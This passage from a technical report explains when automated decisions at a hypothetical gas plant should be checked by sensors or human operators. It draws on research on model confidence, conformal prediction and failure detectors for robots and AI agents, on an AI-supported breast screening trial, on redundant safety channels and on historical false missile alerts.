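Whether to check also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose that 16 of the 20 units lost in a missed leak fall on neighbors and only 4 on the company. At p = 2%, a company that counted only its own losses would expect to lose 0.08 units by ignoring the report and 0.073 by checking it. If the check became slightly more expensive, the company would skip it, even though checking would still save the company and its neighbors a combined total of about 0.3 units per alert.

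Safety regulators try to correct for this. HSE (2025) includes people off-site when it considers who is at greatest risk from an industrial activity. The same reasoning applies to wrong actions. A needless closure may leave a hospital without gas, and police who respond to a false alarm may stop an innocent person at gunpoint. The designers of a gate should include these harms in A, even if none of them fall on the company that runs the system.

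### From no check to two people

The formula also shows when one check is not enough. Consider two responses to the plant's typical alert. Closing the valve at pump 4 needlessly costs 1 unit, as before, while shutting down the whole site needlessly costs 50. Failing to stop a real leak costs 20 either way. With two checks, the plant carries out the second only if the first confirms the leak, and it acts only if both do.

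| Choice | Close the valve | Shut down the site |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.92 | 45.87 |
| Ignore | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| One check | 0.15 | 2.40 |
| Two independent checks | 0.19 | 0.30 |

A second check for the valve costs more than it saves, mainly because it rejects some real leaks. For the site, a single check is worse than ignoring the alert, because a positive result raises the probability of a leak only to 63% and a shutdown this expensive requires at least 71%. A second positive result raises the probability to 97%, assuming the two checks err independently. If a second operator simply trusts the first, the second approval adds delay but little information.

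These comparisons lead to a graded scheme in which actions that would do more harm if wrong get stricter checks, provided there is time.

| Level | When it is suitable | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| No check | A mistake costs less than the check, or waiting is too dangerous | Write a log entry or sound a local alarm |
| Automatic check | A fast rule can remove obvious errors | Check the picture's age and camera before slowing the pumps |
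| Second source | A mistake is costly and other evidence is quickly available | Read the gas sensor before closing the valve |
| One person | The evidence needs judgment, or the action could harm other people | Ask an operator before cutting off gas to a hospital |
| Two people | One wrong approval could do very great harm | Ask two operators before shutting down the site |

Designers of software agents have reached similar conclusions about when to interrupt people. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected benefit of asking a question with the effort it demands of the user. The benefit depends on the stakes, so the same uncertainty can justify a question about a medical diagnosis but not one about a casual game. For the same reason, *Proactive Service Agents* warns that a fixed probability threshold is not generally the best rule.

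Checks that take less effort should usually come first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a busy person for it. The agent's best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. It can be worth searching further while the person is unavailable. Similarly, the plant's software could read the gas sensor before it calls an operator, and keep collecting readings until the operator answers.

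### Whether lives and rights can have a price

All of this requires putting different harms on one scale. If a missed leak could kill someone, setting M at 20 needless closures values a life in terms of lost production, and many people would reject any such figure. The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, but a wrongful arrest doesn't become acceptable because the system saves money elsewhere.

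The value placed on each outcome can also determine when to act. In the malaria study, Bisoffi and colleagues first counted only deaths, from the disease and from the treatment, and found that nurses in rural Burkina Faso should give an adult the standard drug when the probability of malaria is above 7.1%. When they included the drug's cost of €2 and valued each death averted at €3,150, the threshold rose to 52.5%. At €525 per death averted, treating an adult was not worthwhile even if the diagnosis was certain. Wu and colleagues similarly had to value the interruption to business from an evacuation alarm in a hypothetical office building. They assumed it was equivalent to losing 0.2 lives, and the alarm then went off when the probability of collapse exceeded 0.6%.

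One reply is that people who refuse to put numbers on harms still weigh them, because every threshold for action implies a ratio between the harm of failing to act and the harm of acting needlessly. De Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, which implies that a missed case is one to four times as bad as a needless treatment. Calculations based on the expected harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%, which implies a ratio of roughly 30 to 50. Physicians seem to give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent, so the difference may not be a simple mistake. But stating the ratio explicitly lets others see the judgment and challenge it. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends standard values for preventing a death partly to make decisions more consistent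 and transparent.

People can often agree on whether to check an alert even if they have only rough, widely differing estimates of what a missed leak costs. For the plant's typical alert, a quick check is the cheapest choice if a missed leak costs anywhere from 1 to 200 units. If waiting does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the upper end of that range falls to about 34.

British safety law takes a middle position. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, under which an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed a factor that is greater than 1 and depends on the circumstances. At p = 2%,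 the ordinary formula would justify a check costing up to 0.33 units. With a factor of 3, the limit would be about 1.1. The factor gives safety extra weight, but using it still requires an estimate of the benefits.

Fixed rules can avoid the calculation at the moment of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule that a software agent should ask a person if the chance of success is too low, if the cost exceeds a set budget, or if the action is on a list of irreversible ones. An action on the list needs approval however confident the agent is. Such rules are especially useful where rights are at stake, because approval can provide authority as well as information. A judge who signs a search warrant, for example, authorizes the search as well as assessing the evidence. Some laws list decisions that require human review.

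US pipeline regulation uses both methods. *Pipeline Safety*, a rule from the federal pipeline regulator PHMSA, requires remote-control or automatic valves, or equivalent technology, on most new pipelines at least six inches in diameter. Operators of older lines in populated or environmentally sensitive areas must assess for themselves whether they need such valves. The National Academies found shortcomings in the guidance for these assessments, including the guidance on comparing benefits and costs. This is a practical argument for the fixed rule, since the quality of a calculation depends on the quality of the operators' estimates.

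Even with a list, someone has to decide which harms are serious enough to put an action on it. A rule can also cause harm if it ignores how quickly an action is needed. Requiring a person to approve every emergency stop would create the same problem as Uber's one-second delay, but with a longer wait.

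## What triggers a check

The plant can trigger a check based on the action alone, for example by checking every valve closure. It can also base the trigger on the evidence, and involve an operator only when something suggests that the model has misread the sensor data.

| Trigger | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The proposed action | Check if the action is on the list | Check or no check | Misses harmful actions that nobody listed |
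| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence | Check if it is below a limit | Check or no check | Passes confident errors |
| Conformal prediction | The model's score for each possible answer | Drop answers below a cut-off, and check if more than one remains | A set of possible answers | The cut-off loses its validity when the scene changes |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | The picture, or the model's internal numbers for it | Check if it is too far from known examples | Check or no check | Passes familiar scenes that the model misreads |
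| Repeated readings | Several answers to the same picture | Check if they disagree | Check or no check | Passes errors that the model repeats |
| Learned deferral | The picture, and records of how the model and people did on others | Check if a person is likely to do enough better | The choice of who decides | Goes out of date when staff or conditions change |

### Fixed lists

A fixed list of commands that trigger a check doesn't depend on the picture, so it also holds closure commands for review when the model is confident but wrong. Engineers can test this rule completely because it only looks up a command's name.

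A list of actions that trigger a check can miss other actions with the same effect. If closing the valve is on the list but slowing the pumps is not, software can stop the flow without a check by slowing the pumps ten times, by a tenth of full speed each time. It is safer to list effects, such as any series of commands that halves the flow within an hour. A list also requires a check whether a leak is obvious or doubtful, so a more accurate model reduces the number of checks only if it raises fewer alerts.

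### Confidence thresholds and Chow's rule

A confidence threshold saves checks on the cases where the model seems sure. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to put it in research on character recognition, which he published in 1957 and 1970. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is right, E the loss from an error and D the loss from deferring to a person. Acting on the answer costs (1 − q)E on average, and deferring costs D. Chow's rule is therefore to defer when

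1 − q > D/E.

If an error is 20 times as costly as a deferral, the system should defer whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

This is a special case of the two limits in the previous section. If both kinds of mistake cause a loss of E and the check is always right, those limits become D/E and 1 − D/E, and the system checks every case between them. At the plant, a missed leak is far worse than a needless closure, so the two limits need separate calculations.

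In practice, nobody knows q, and the 87% confidence on the plant's display is no substitute for it. To measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, engineers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

It may seem that asking several times would give a more reliable figure. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model. It received first-person kitchen videos and listed ten guesses about what the person would do next. The researchers ran it five times on each clip and combined the lists in three ways. These are the results on one of their two sets of videos:

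| Method | True action ranked first | True action in the top ten | Calibration error of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 16.0% | 42.5% | 0.24 |
| Agreement among five runs | 16.2% | 40.1% | 0.60 |
| Agreement weighted by stated confidence | 16.2% | 40.3% | 0.62 |
| Pairwise ranking of all the guesses | 15.1% | 48.7% | 0.70 |

Pairwise ranking included the true action most often, but its confidence in its top choice was the least reliable. When the researchers used agreement between runs as the measure of confidence, it differed from accuracy by 60 percentage points on average, because the runs often agreed on a wrong action. The gap between one run and five was similar in the second set of videos. The task was very hard because the action had not yet begun, and a stronger model on an easier task might do better.

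A badly calibrated confidence score can still rank cases usefully. Pairwise ranking was poorly calibrated in Du and colleagues' tests, but as they raised the confidence required for action, it stayed more accurate than the other methods on the remaining cases. Engineers can use such a score if they set the cut-off from recorded outcomes and do not treat the score as a probability.

### Conformal prediction

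Conformal prediction is a method for setting that cut-off. Suppose the plant's engineers collect 99 alerts and find out whether each one showed gas, steam or neither. They then give each alert a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A score of 0.05 means the model assigned the correct label a probability of 95%, and a score of 0.90 means it assigned only 10%.

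The engineers then sort the scores from smallest to largest. With N calibration scenes and an error target of ε, the cut-off is the score at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. For each new alert, the software keeps every label whose probability is at least 0.20, and it requests help if more than one label survives.

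| New alert | Gas | Steam | Neither | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Gas | Go ahead |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | Gas and steam | Ask the operator |

If the new alert comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and when it does, the software keeps the correct label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces a looser cut-off, so the software keeps more labels and the operator receives more requests.

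The 90% is an average over alerts like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee 90% for real leaks, which make up about one in twelve of the plant's alerts. If the software dropped the label "gas" for every real leak and kept the correct label for every other alert, it would still be right about 92% of the time and meet its target. The engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately on real leaks, but collecting 99 of those takes much longer.

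The average also includes the alerts that go to the operator. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts leave several labels and 40 leave only one. All ten permitted errors could be among those 40, in which case a quarter of the actions that go ahead without a person would be wrong. The true rate also depends on which 99 scenes the engineers happened to collect, and it typically lies within about three percentage points of 90%.

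Finally, the guarantee does not apply if the new scenes differ from the old ones. A new camera, a colder season or a model update can make the cut-off invalid, and the calculation does not show when this has happened.

### Choosing between acting, asking and retraining

Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots with language-model planners in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). Their robot asked a person when more than one plan passed the cut-off, but they assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose.

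Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, removed that assumption. Their system generates ten possible movements for a robot arm. A second model predicts what the cameras would show after each movement, and a Gemini model describes the predicted results in words. A verifier, also a Gemini model, assigns a probability to each description and to "none of the above".

If only one movement passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several pass, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm, and the researchers train the robot on the corrections. At the plant, the equivalent distinction would be between an unclear picture, which an operator might resolve, and a type of equipment that the model cannot interpret.

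The researchers calibrated the system on 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, with an error target of 15%. Because one movement affects the next scene, they scored each whole task by its worst step. In tests on 40 more combinations, the system kept the correct options at least 85% of the time.

The number of questions the robot asked depended heavily on the method used to obtain the probabilities. When the verifier reasoned step by step first, it overestimated ambiguity, and in some tests the robot asked almost every time. Having the model first list what the user might want worked better. For example, "my dominant-hand side" could mean left or right. The model then judged each movement against each possibility.

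In a task where the robot put a cup into one of two bins, the system needed a person to intervene in 6% of steps on average, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several versions of the robot's control model triggered the request. In a second task, inserting a block into a hole, the system did only slightly better than the watching person (5% against 6%).

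These tests were small, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for each task. The guarantee also assumes that the written descriptions match what the movements would do. If the predicted picture is wrong, the verifier can choose the best description and still choose a bad movement. Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the verifier after each round of training because the robot's movements had changed.

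### Unfamiliar input and repeated readings

A detector of unfamiliar input tries to notice that a scene has changed. It usually turns the picture into a list of numbers and measures the distance to examples it already has. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new list of numbers, μ is the average of the known ones and Σ describes how they vary. A difference counts for more if the known examples hardly vary in that direction. The trigger requests a check when d is above a limit.

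But unfamiliar does not mean wrong. A freshly painted pump may look strange to the detector and cause no errors, while the steam that the model mistakes for gas may appear every day. Repeated readings can reveal that the model is wavering, but they do little against errors that it repeats, as Miah and colleagues found with unsuitable pictures. (Disagreement between different models is a separate method.)

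Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared such signals on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take pictures and an instruction and output movements. They tried to predict from the models' internal signals whether a run would fail. The table shows their results for one model, OpenVLA, in simulation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that a trigger flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%.

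| Signal | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty of the model's output | 51% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance from known examples | 67% | 51% |
| Distance to the nearest known examples | 76% | 64% |
| Spread of ten repeated outputs (EigenScore) | 66% | 67% |
| Detector trained on failures (Hide-and-Seek) | 85% | 83% |

The distance measures did worse on new tasks, where a detector of unfamiliar input should be most useful. Everything in a new task is somewhat unfamiliar, so distance no longer separates the runs that fail from those that succeed. The spread of repeated outputs held up better, but measuring it requires running a large model ten times at every step, so it was left out of the tests on a real robot.

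### Triggers trained on past failures

The detector in the last row of the table learns to recognize failure. This is difficult because the records show only that a run failed, not which step went wrong. If a robot does everything right until it drops a dish at the end, marking every step of that run as a failure would train the detector to flag good movements.

Park and colleagues instead trained the detector to make its highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful run by a set margin. They also trained it to give higher scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run than before it. On two sets of new tasks with a real robot arm, its balanced accuracy was 91% and 97%.

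It also took only about a thousandth of a second per step. A vision-language model that judged the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate. The researchers set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction. Their guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures, which would matter more at the plant.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) describes another trigger of this kind. The robot's model outputs each movement as a string of tokens, small units like the pieces of words in a language model. A small network uses four measures of uncertainty for every token to determine whether the robot should go ahead or request help. People labeled the network's training data either by marking each step that needed help or by recording only whether the whole run succeeded.

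| Trigger, on familiar tasks | Share of needed requests made | Share of requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on labeled steps | 78% | 80% |
| INSIGHT, trained on whole runs | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal prediction, using labeled steps | 82% | 32% |

The conformal trigger in the table used the uncertainty of the whole output as its score. It met its target of missing at most 20% of the steps that needed help, but two thirds of its requests were unnecessary. Both this trigger and the average in the first row of the previous table reduce a long series of signals to one number. INSIGHT instead uses how uncertainty rises and falls during a movement, which seems to carry more information.

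When Karli and colleagues moved the objects or introduced new ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The conformal trigger still caught most failures, but it produced so many false requests that its accuracy was close to chance. INSIGHT also got worse, but less so when it was trained on labeled steps. Those labels take a lot of work and are partly subjective, since someone has to judge whether each movement helps with the task.

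A warning also has to come early enough. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, trained a robot model to estimate the uncertainty of its own movements. When they set the uncertainty limit so that 10% of successful runs caused a false alarm, the warning came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure. That may be enough time for a fixed rule to stop an arm, but it is hardly enough for a person to look at a picture. The researchers left using the signal to trigger a recovery for future work, and they note that it does not certify safety on unfamiliar input.

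### Learned deferral

All of these triggers are based only on whether the model might be wrong. Learned deferral also estimates whether the person would do better, using past cases where the correct answer, the model's answer and a person's answer are all known.

Let m be the chance that the model is right about a particular picture and h the chance that the person is. Acting on the model's answer costs (1 − m)E on average, while deferring costs (1 − h)E + D. The system should therefore defer when

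h − m > D/E.

If the person is always right, h equals 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. If an error is again 20 times as bad as a deferral, the person's chance of being right must exceed the model's by more than five percentage points to justify deferring.

| Picture | Model right | Operator right | Chow's rule | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint plume in infrared | 70% | 65% | Ask | Do not ask |
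| Pump partly hidden by a pipe | 96% | 99% | Do not ask | Do not ask |
| Steam from a known vent | 90% | 99% | Ask | Ask |

For the faint plume, Chow's rule would send the picture to a person who is more likely than the model to be wrong. Learned deferral avoids this, but the model's answer is still wrong 30% of the time, so reading a gas sensor is better.

The method needs many records of human decisions, and these go out of date. An experienced operator may retire, or the same operator may do worse at the end of a night shift. Once in use, the system collects human answers mainly on the cases it defers, so it learns little about how well people would have handled the rest. The plant could fill this gap by sending operators a small random sample of the other cases.

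### Routing by risk score in breast screening

The best-tested trigger of this general kind determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European screening programs normally use two. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the mammograms that need only one.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the AI group. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 or more they could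 also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. When the software failed, as it did for 342 examinations, the women received standard double reading.

The main outcome, interval cancer, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported this outcome.

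| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

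The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces them. It did meet its aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher, though by a small margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the method.

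The radiologists also had the scores and the marks, so the extra cancers found can't be attributed to the routing alone. The scores were meant partly to make them more alert when reading high-risk examinations and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones. Such suggestions can also mislead radiologists, but those in the trial often overruled the system, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it placed in the highest-risk 1.2%. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in a Swedish program with a low recall rate, so the results may differ elsewhere.

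### Confident errors

A low score indicates high confidence that there is no cancer, but it is sometimes wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used old mammograms to test the version of Transpara that MASAI used. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

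Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again at 46 interval cancers and classified 41% of the earlier examinations as truly negative. An AI system marked the correct site in 35% of the 46 cases and a wrong site in 24%. Results were worse in a small group of patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 cancers that screening missed in these patients. The AI tool gave eight of them a low score and marked the correct site in only three. A high score can therefore trigger a second reading even when the AI has marked the wrong part of the breast.

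These figures show that a trigger based on the model's own assessment can miss the same cases as the people it is supposed to help. They don't measure the systems' overall accuracy, because interval cancers are by definition missed cases.

At the plant, a jet of steam could get past most of the triggers. If the model labels the steam as gas with 97% confidence, the alert passes a 95% threshold, and only one label passes the conformal cut-off. Steam is too familiar to set off the detector of unfamiliar input, and repeated readings give the same result. If 30 of the week's 100 false alerts are like this, the valve closes needlessly at least 30 times, even if the operator never makes a mistake, because those alerts never reach the operator.

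Confidence is even harder to use when the stakes are very high. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a check, Chow's rule allows the system to act alone only when its confidence is above 99.9%. The engineers would need about 3,000 alerts at that confidence without an error to have good evidence that the figure is accurate (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At 16 alerts a day, this would take more than six months even if every alert qualified, and the engineers might have to start again after a model update.

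A trigger that depends on the stakes avoids this problem. If every valve closure needs a check, the plant has about 16 checks a day. At five minutes each, they take 80 minutes of an operator's time. An operator can manage that in normal conditions, but a surge of alerts could overwhelm the control room.

The stakes should therefore set the minimum check, and uncertainty should only add to it. For example, every closure at pump 4 could require a reading from the gas sensor, however confident the model is. Low confidence, an unfamiliar picture or disagreement between readings would also bring in an operator. MASAI had such a minimum because a low score removed the second radiologist but never the first. The first radiologist could also find cancers the AI had missed, whereas the plant's operator sees only readings that raised an alert.

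## Second sensors and fixed safety limits

A gas sensor beside pump 4 can reveal a false alert that every image-based trigger misses. In a catalytic gas sensor, flammable gas burns on a small heated bead, and the sensor measures the extra heat. Steam does not burn, so it should not set off the sensor even if it looks just like gas on the screen.

Asking again about the picture P cannot add to its information about the leak L, but a gas reading G can:

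I(L; P, G) = I(L; P) + I(L; G | P).

The last term is the information the gas reading adds once the picture is known. It is above zero if, for the same picture, the reading still depends on whether gas is leaking.

The gas sensor can miss a plume that wind carries away from it. But wind does not make steam look like gas, so the camera and the sensor tend to fail for different reasons.

### How channels vote

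Safety engineers call a sensor and its wiring a channel, and they often combine several channels by voting. In "two out of three" (2oo3) voting, two of the three devices must vote for a shutdown before it happens (Kenexis, *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting*, 2018).

Suppose each channel misses a real hazard with probability 0.01 and raises a false alarm in a harmless case with probability 0.01, and that the channels err independently. If either of two channels can trigger the shutdown, the pair misses a hazard only when both miss it, which has probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But a false alarm from either one is enough, so the probability of a needless shutdown is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Requiring both channels to agree swaps the two figures. With two out of three, either kind of error needs at least two wrong channels:

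3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

| Rule for acting | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A gate that closes the valve only when the gas sensor confirms the camera's report is a two-out-of-two vote, so it lets more leaks continue than acting on the camera's report alone would. The plant can stop some of those leaks by also letting the gas sensor close the valve whenever it measures a very high concentration, even if the camera has reported nothing.

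Two-out-of-three voting also keeps the system working while someone repairs a broken channel. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes this for three controllers. If one is stuck voting for a shutdown, either of the others can trigger it. If one is stuck voting against, the other two must agree to shut down.

### Failures that channels share

The figures in the table depend on the channels failing independently, and real channels often don't. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* gives the example of two pressure sensors connected to the pipe through one small opening, called a tap. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor can detect high pressure. The same happens if a technician miscalibrates both sensors. These are common-cause failures, in which one fault or condition disables several supposedly separate checks.

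The usual way to estimate their effect is the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. If β is 10% and each channel's total failure probability is 0.01, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability of a channel failing on its own is 0.009.

| Rule for acting | Misses, no shared failures | Misses, 10% shared |
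|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Shared failures now cause about four fifths of the misses in the two-out-of-three system. Adding a fourth or a tenth sensor of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 0.001. The two-out-of-two system misses slightly less often than before, because two sensors that fail together cause one miss instead of two. exida, a functional safety company, calls this counterintuitive and points out that shared failures also cause more false trips, which such a system is meant to prevent.

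Testing helps with faults that stay hidden until someone looks for them. Let λ be the rate of such faults in one channel and τ the time between tests. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that the system fails when needed as roughly

either of two: [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ/2

two of three: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2.

The second term, for shared failures, is the same in both, so changing the voting rule does not change it. Testing twice as often cuts the first term to a quarter of its value, but the second only to half.

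β is hard to estimate. A checklist in IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. With channels as reliable as these, once β passes about 3%, shared failures outweigh independent ones in a two-out-of-three vote, so most values in that range are high enough to undo much of the benefit. Another checklist, from 1987, gives values up to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary and that many of its questions are hard even for a system's designers to answer.

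For errors of interpretation, the shared fraction can be far higher. Suppose the plant adds a second infrared camera, and 80% of the false alarms come from steam that triggers both. Requiring the cameras to agree would reduce the week's 100 false alerts only to about 80. Requiring confirmation from a gas sensor instead would leave 5, if the sensor wrongly confirmed 5% of the 100.

Rausand and Lundteigen recommend separating the channels and using different hardware and software. For pump 4, this could mean a separate power supply for the gas sensor and a different technician to calibrate it. Some industries avoid such variety, though, because staff who maintain several kinds of equipment may make more mistakes.

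### Confirming a missile attack

The US missile warning system uses two physical principles to determine whether an attack is real, a practice known as dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, explains that satellites first detect the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and ground radars then track the missile. For long-range missiles from the Soviet Union, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive, radar tracking would begin several minutes after the satellite detection. According to the Department of the Air Force, neither satellite nor radar data alone can provide unambiguous strategic warning.

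The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detected many other things. From January 1979 to June 1980, US officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. Nobody had ever called a conference at the last level, which includes the president. Two of the four events involved real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two were errors in the computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command.

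On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles because a test scenario had entered the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memo, Odom (1979) recommended giving the president Defense Secretary Harold Brown's full explanation, in which Brown wrote that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at two other command posts, which received sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a conference dismissed the threat in under six minutes. By then, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard, and at least ten fighters had taken off.

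Some of this history remains unclear. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, ran a more alarming headline saying that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

On June 3, 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

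The error was recognizable because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, so its staff couldn't see what they were sending. The staff added software to recognize the fault, but it failed to stop the same error three days later.

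In both years, the sensors worked correctly and the error came from the computer that processed their data. Having both infrared and radar sensors would have been little use if their data had reached the officers only through that computer, so the direct lines mattered as much as the difference between the sensors. In response, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions before alerting crews, and NORAD stopped putting missile counts in its test messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the separate site that NORAD built for testing software after the 1979 error.

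On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported five missiles rising from the United States. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) conclude in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds had probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Its designers had chosen to view the missile fields at a grazing angle to reduce background light, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up.

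The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false mainly because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could detect missiles only minutes later, when they rose above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimated that satellites gave perhaps 30 minutes of warning and radar as much as 15, so waiting for radar would have used up about half the time.

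Petrov checked whether the warning was plausible, and this worked partly by luck. Forden notes that reflections resembling hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire. The Soviet Union apparently later added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle. It still used infrared, but sunlight reflected off the clouds could not blind both satellites at once. A second measurement therefore doesn't always need to use a different physical principle, as long as the fault that matters cannot affect both measurements.

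The second source must also cover the same threat. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, writes that the Soviet radars of the time left the northern and northwestern approaches open, while the satellites could not detect launches from submarine patrol areas. If only one sensor can detect a launch, the other's failure to detect it is not evidence of a false alarm.

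People still disagree about how safe all this was. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had not come close to launching its weapons, though they asked whether officers could have recognized a real attack if false data had preceded it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The two-source rule has a good record in these cases, but there are few of them.

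The rule is also relaxed when time is short. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines US rules from 2011 for missiles aimed at troops in a region. Because these missiles arrive quickly, the rules put speed ahead of certainty and allow more false reports. Troops lose little by taking cover unnecessarily, but strategic warning must be unambiguous because it could lead to a nuclear response.

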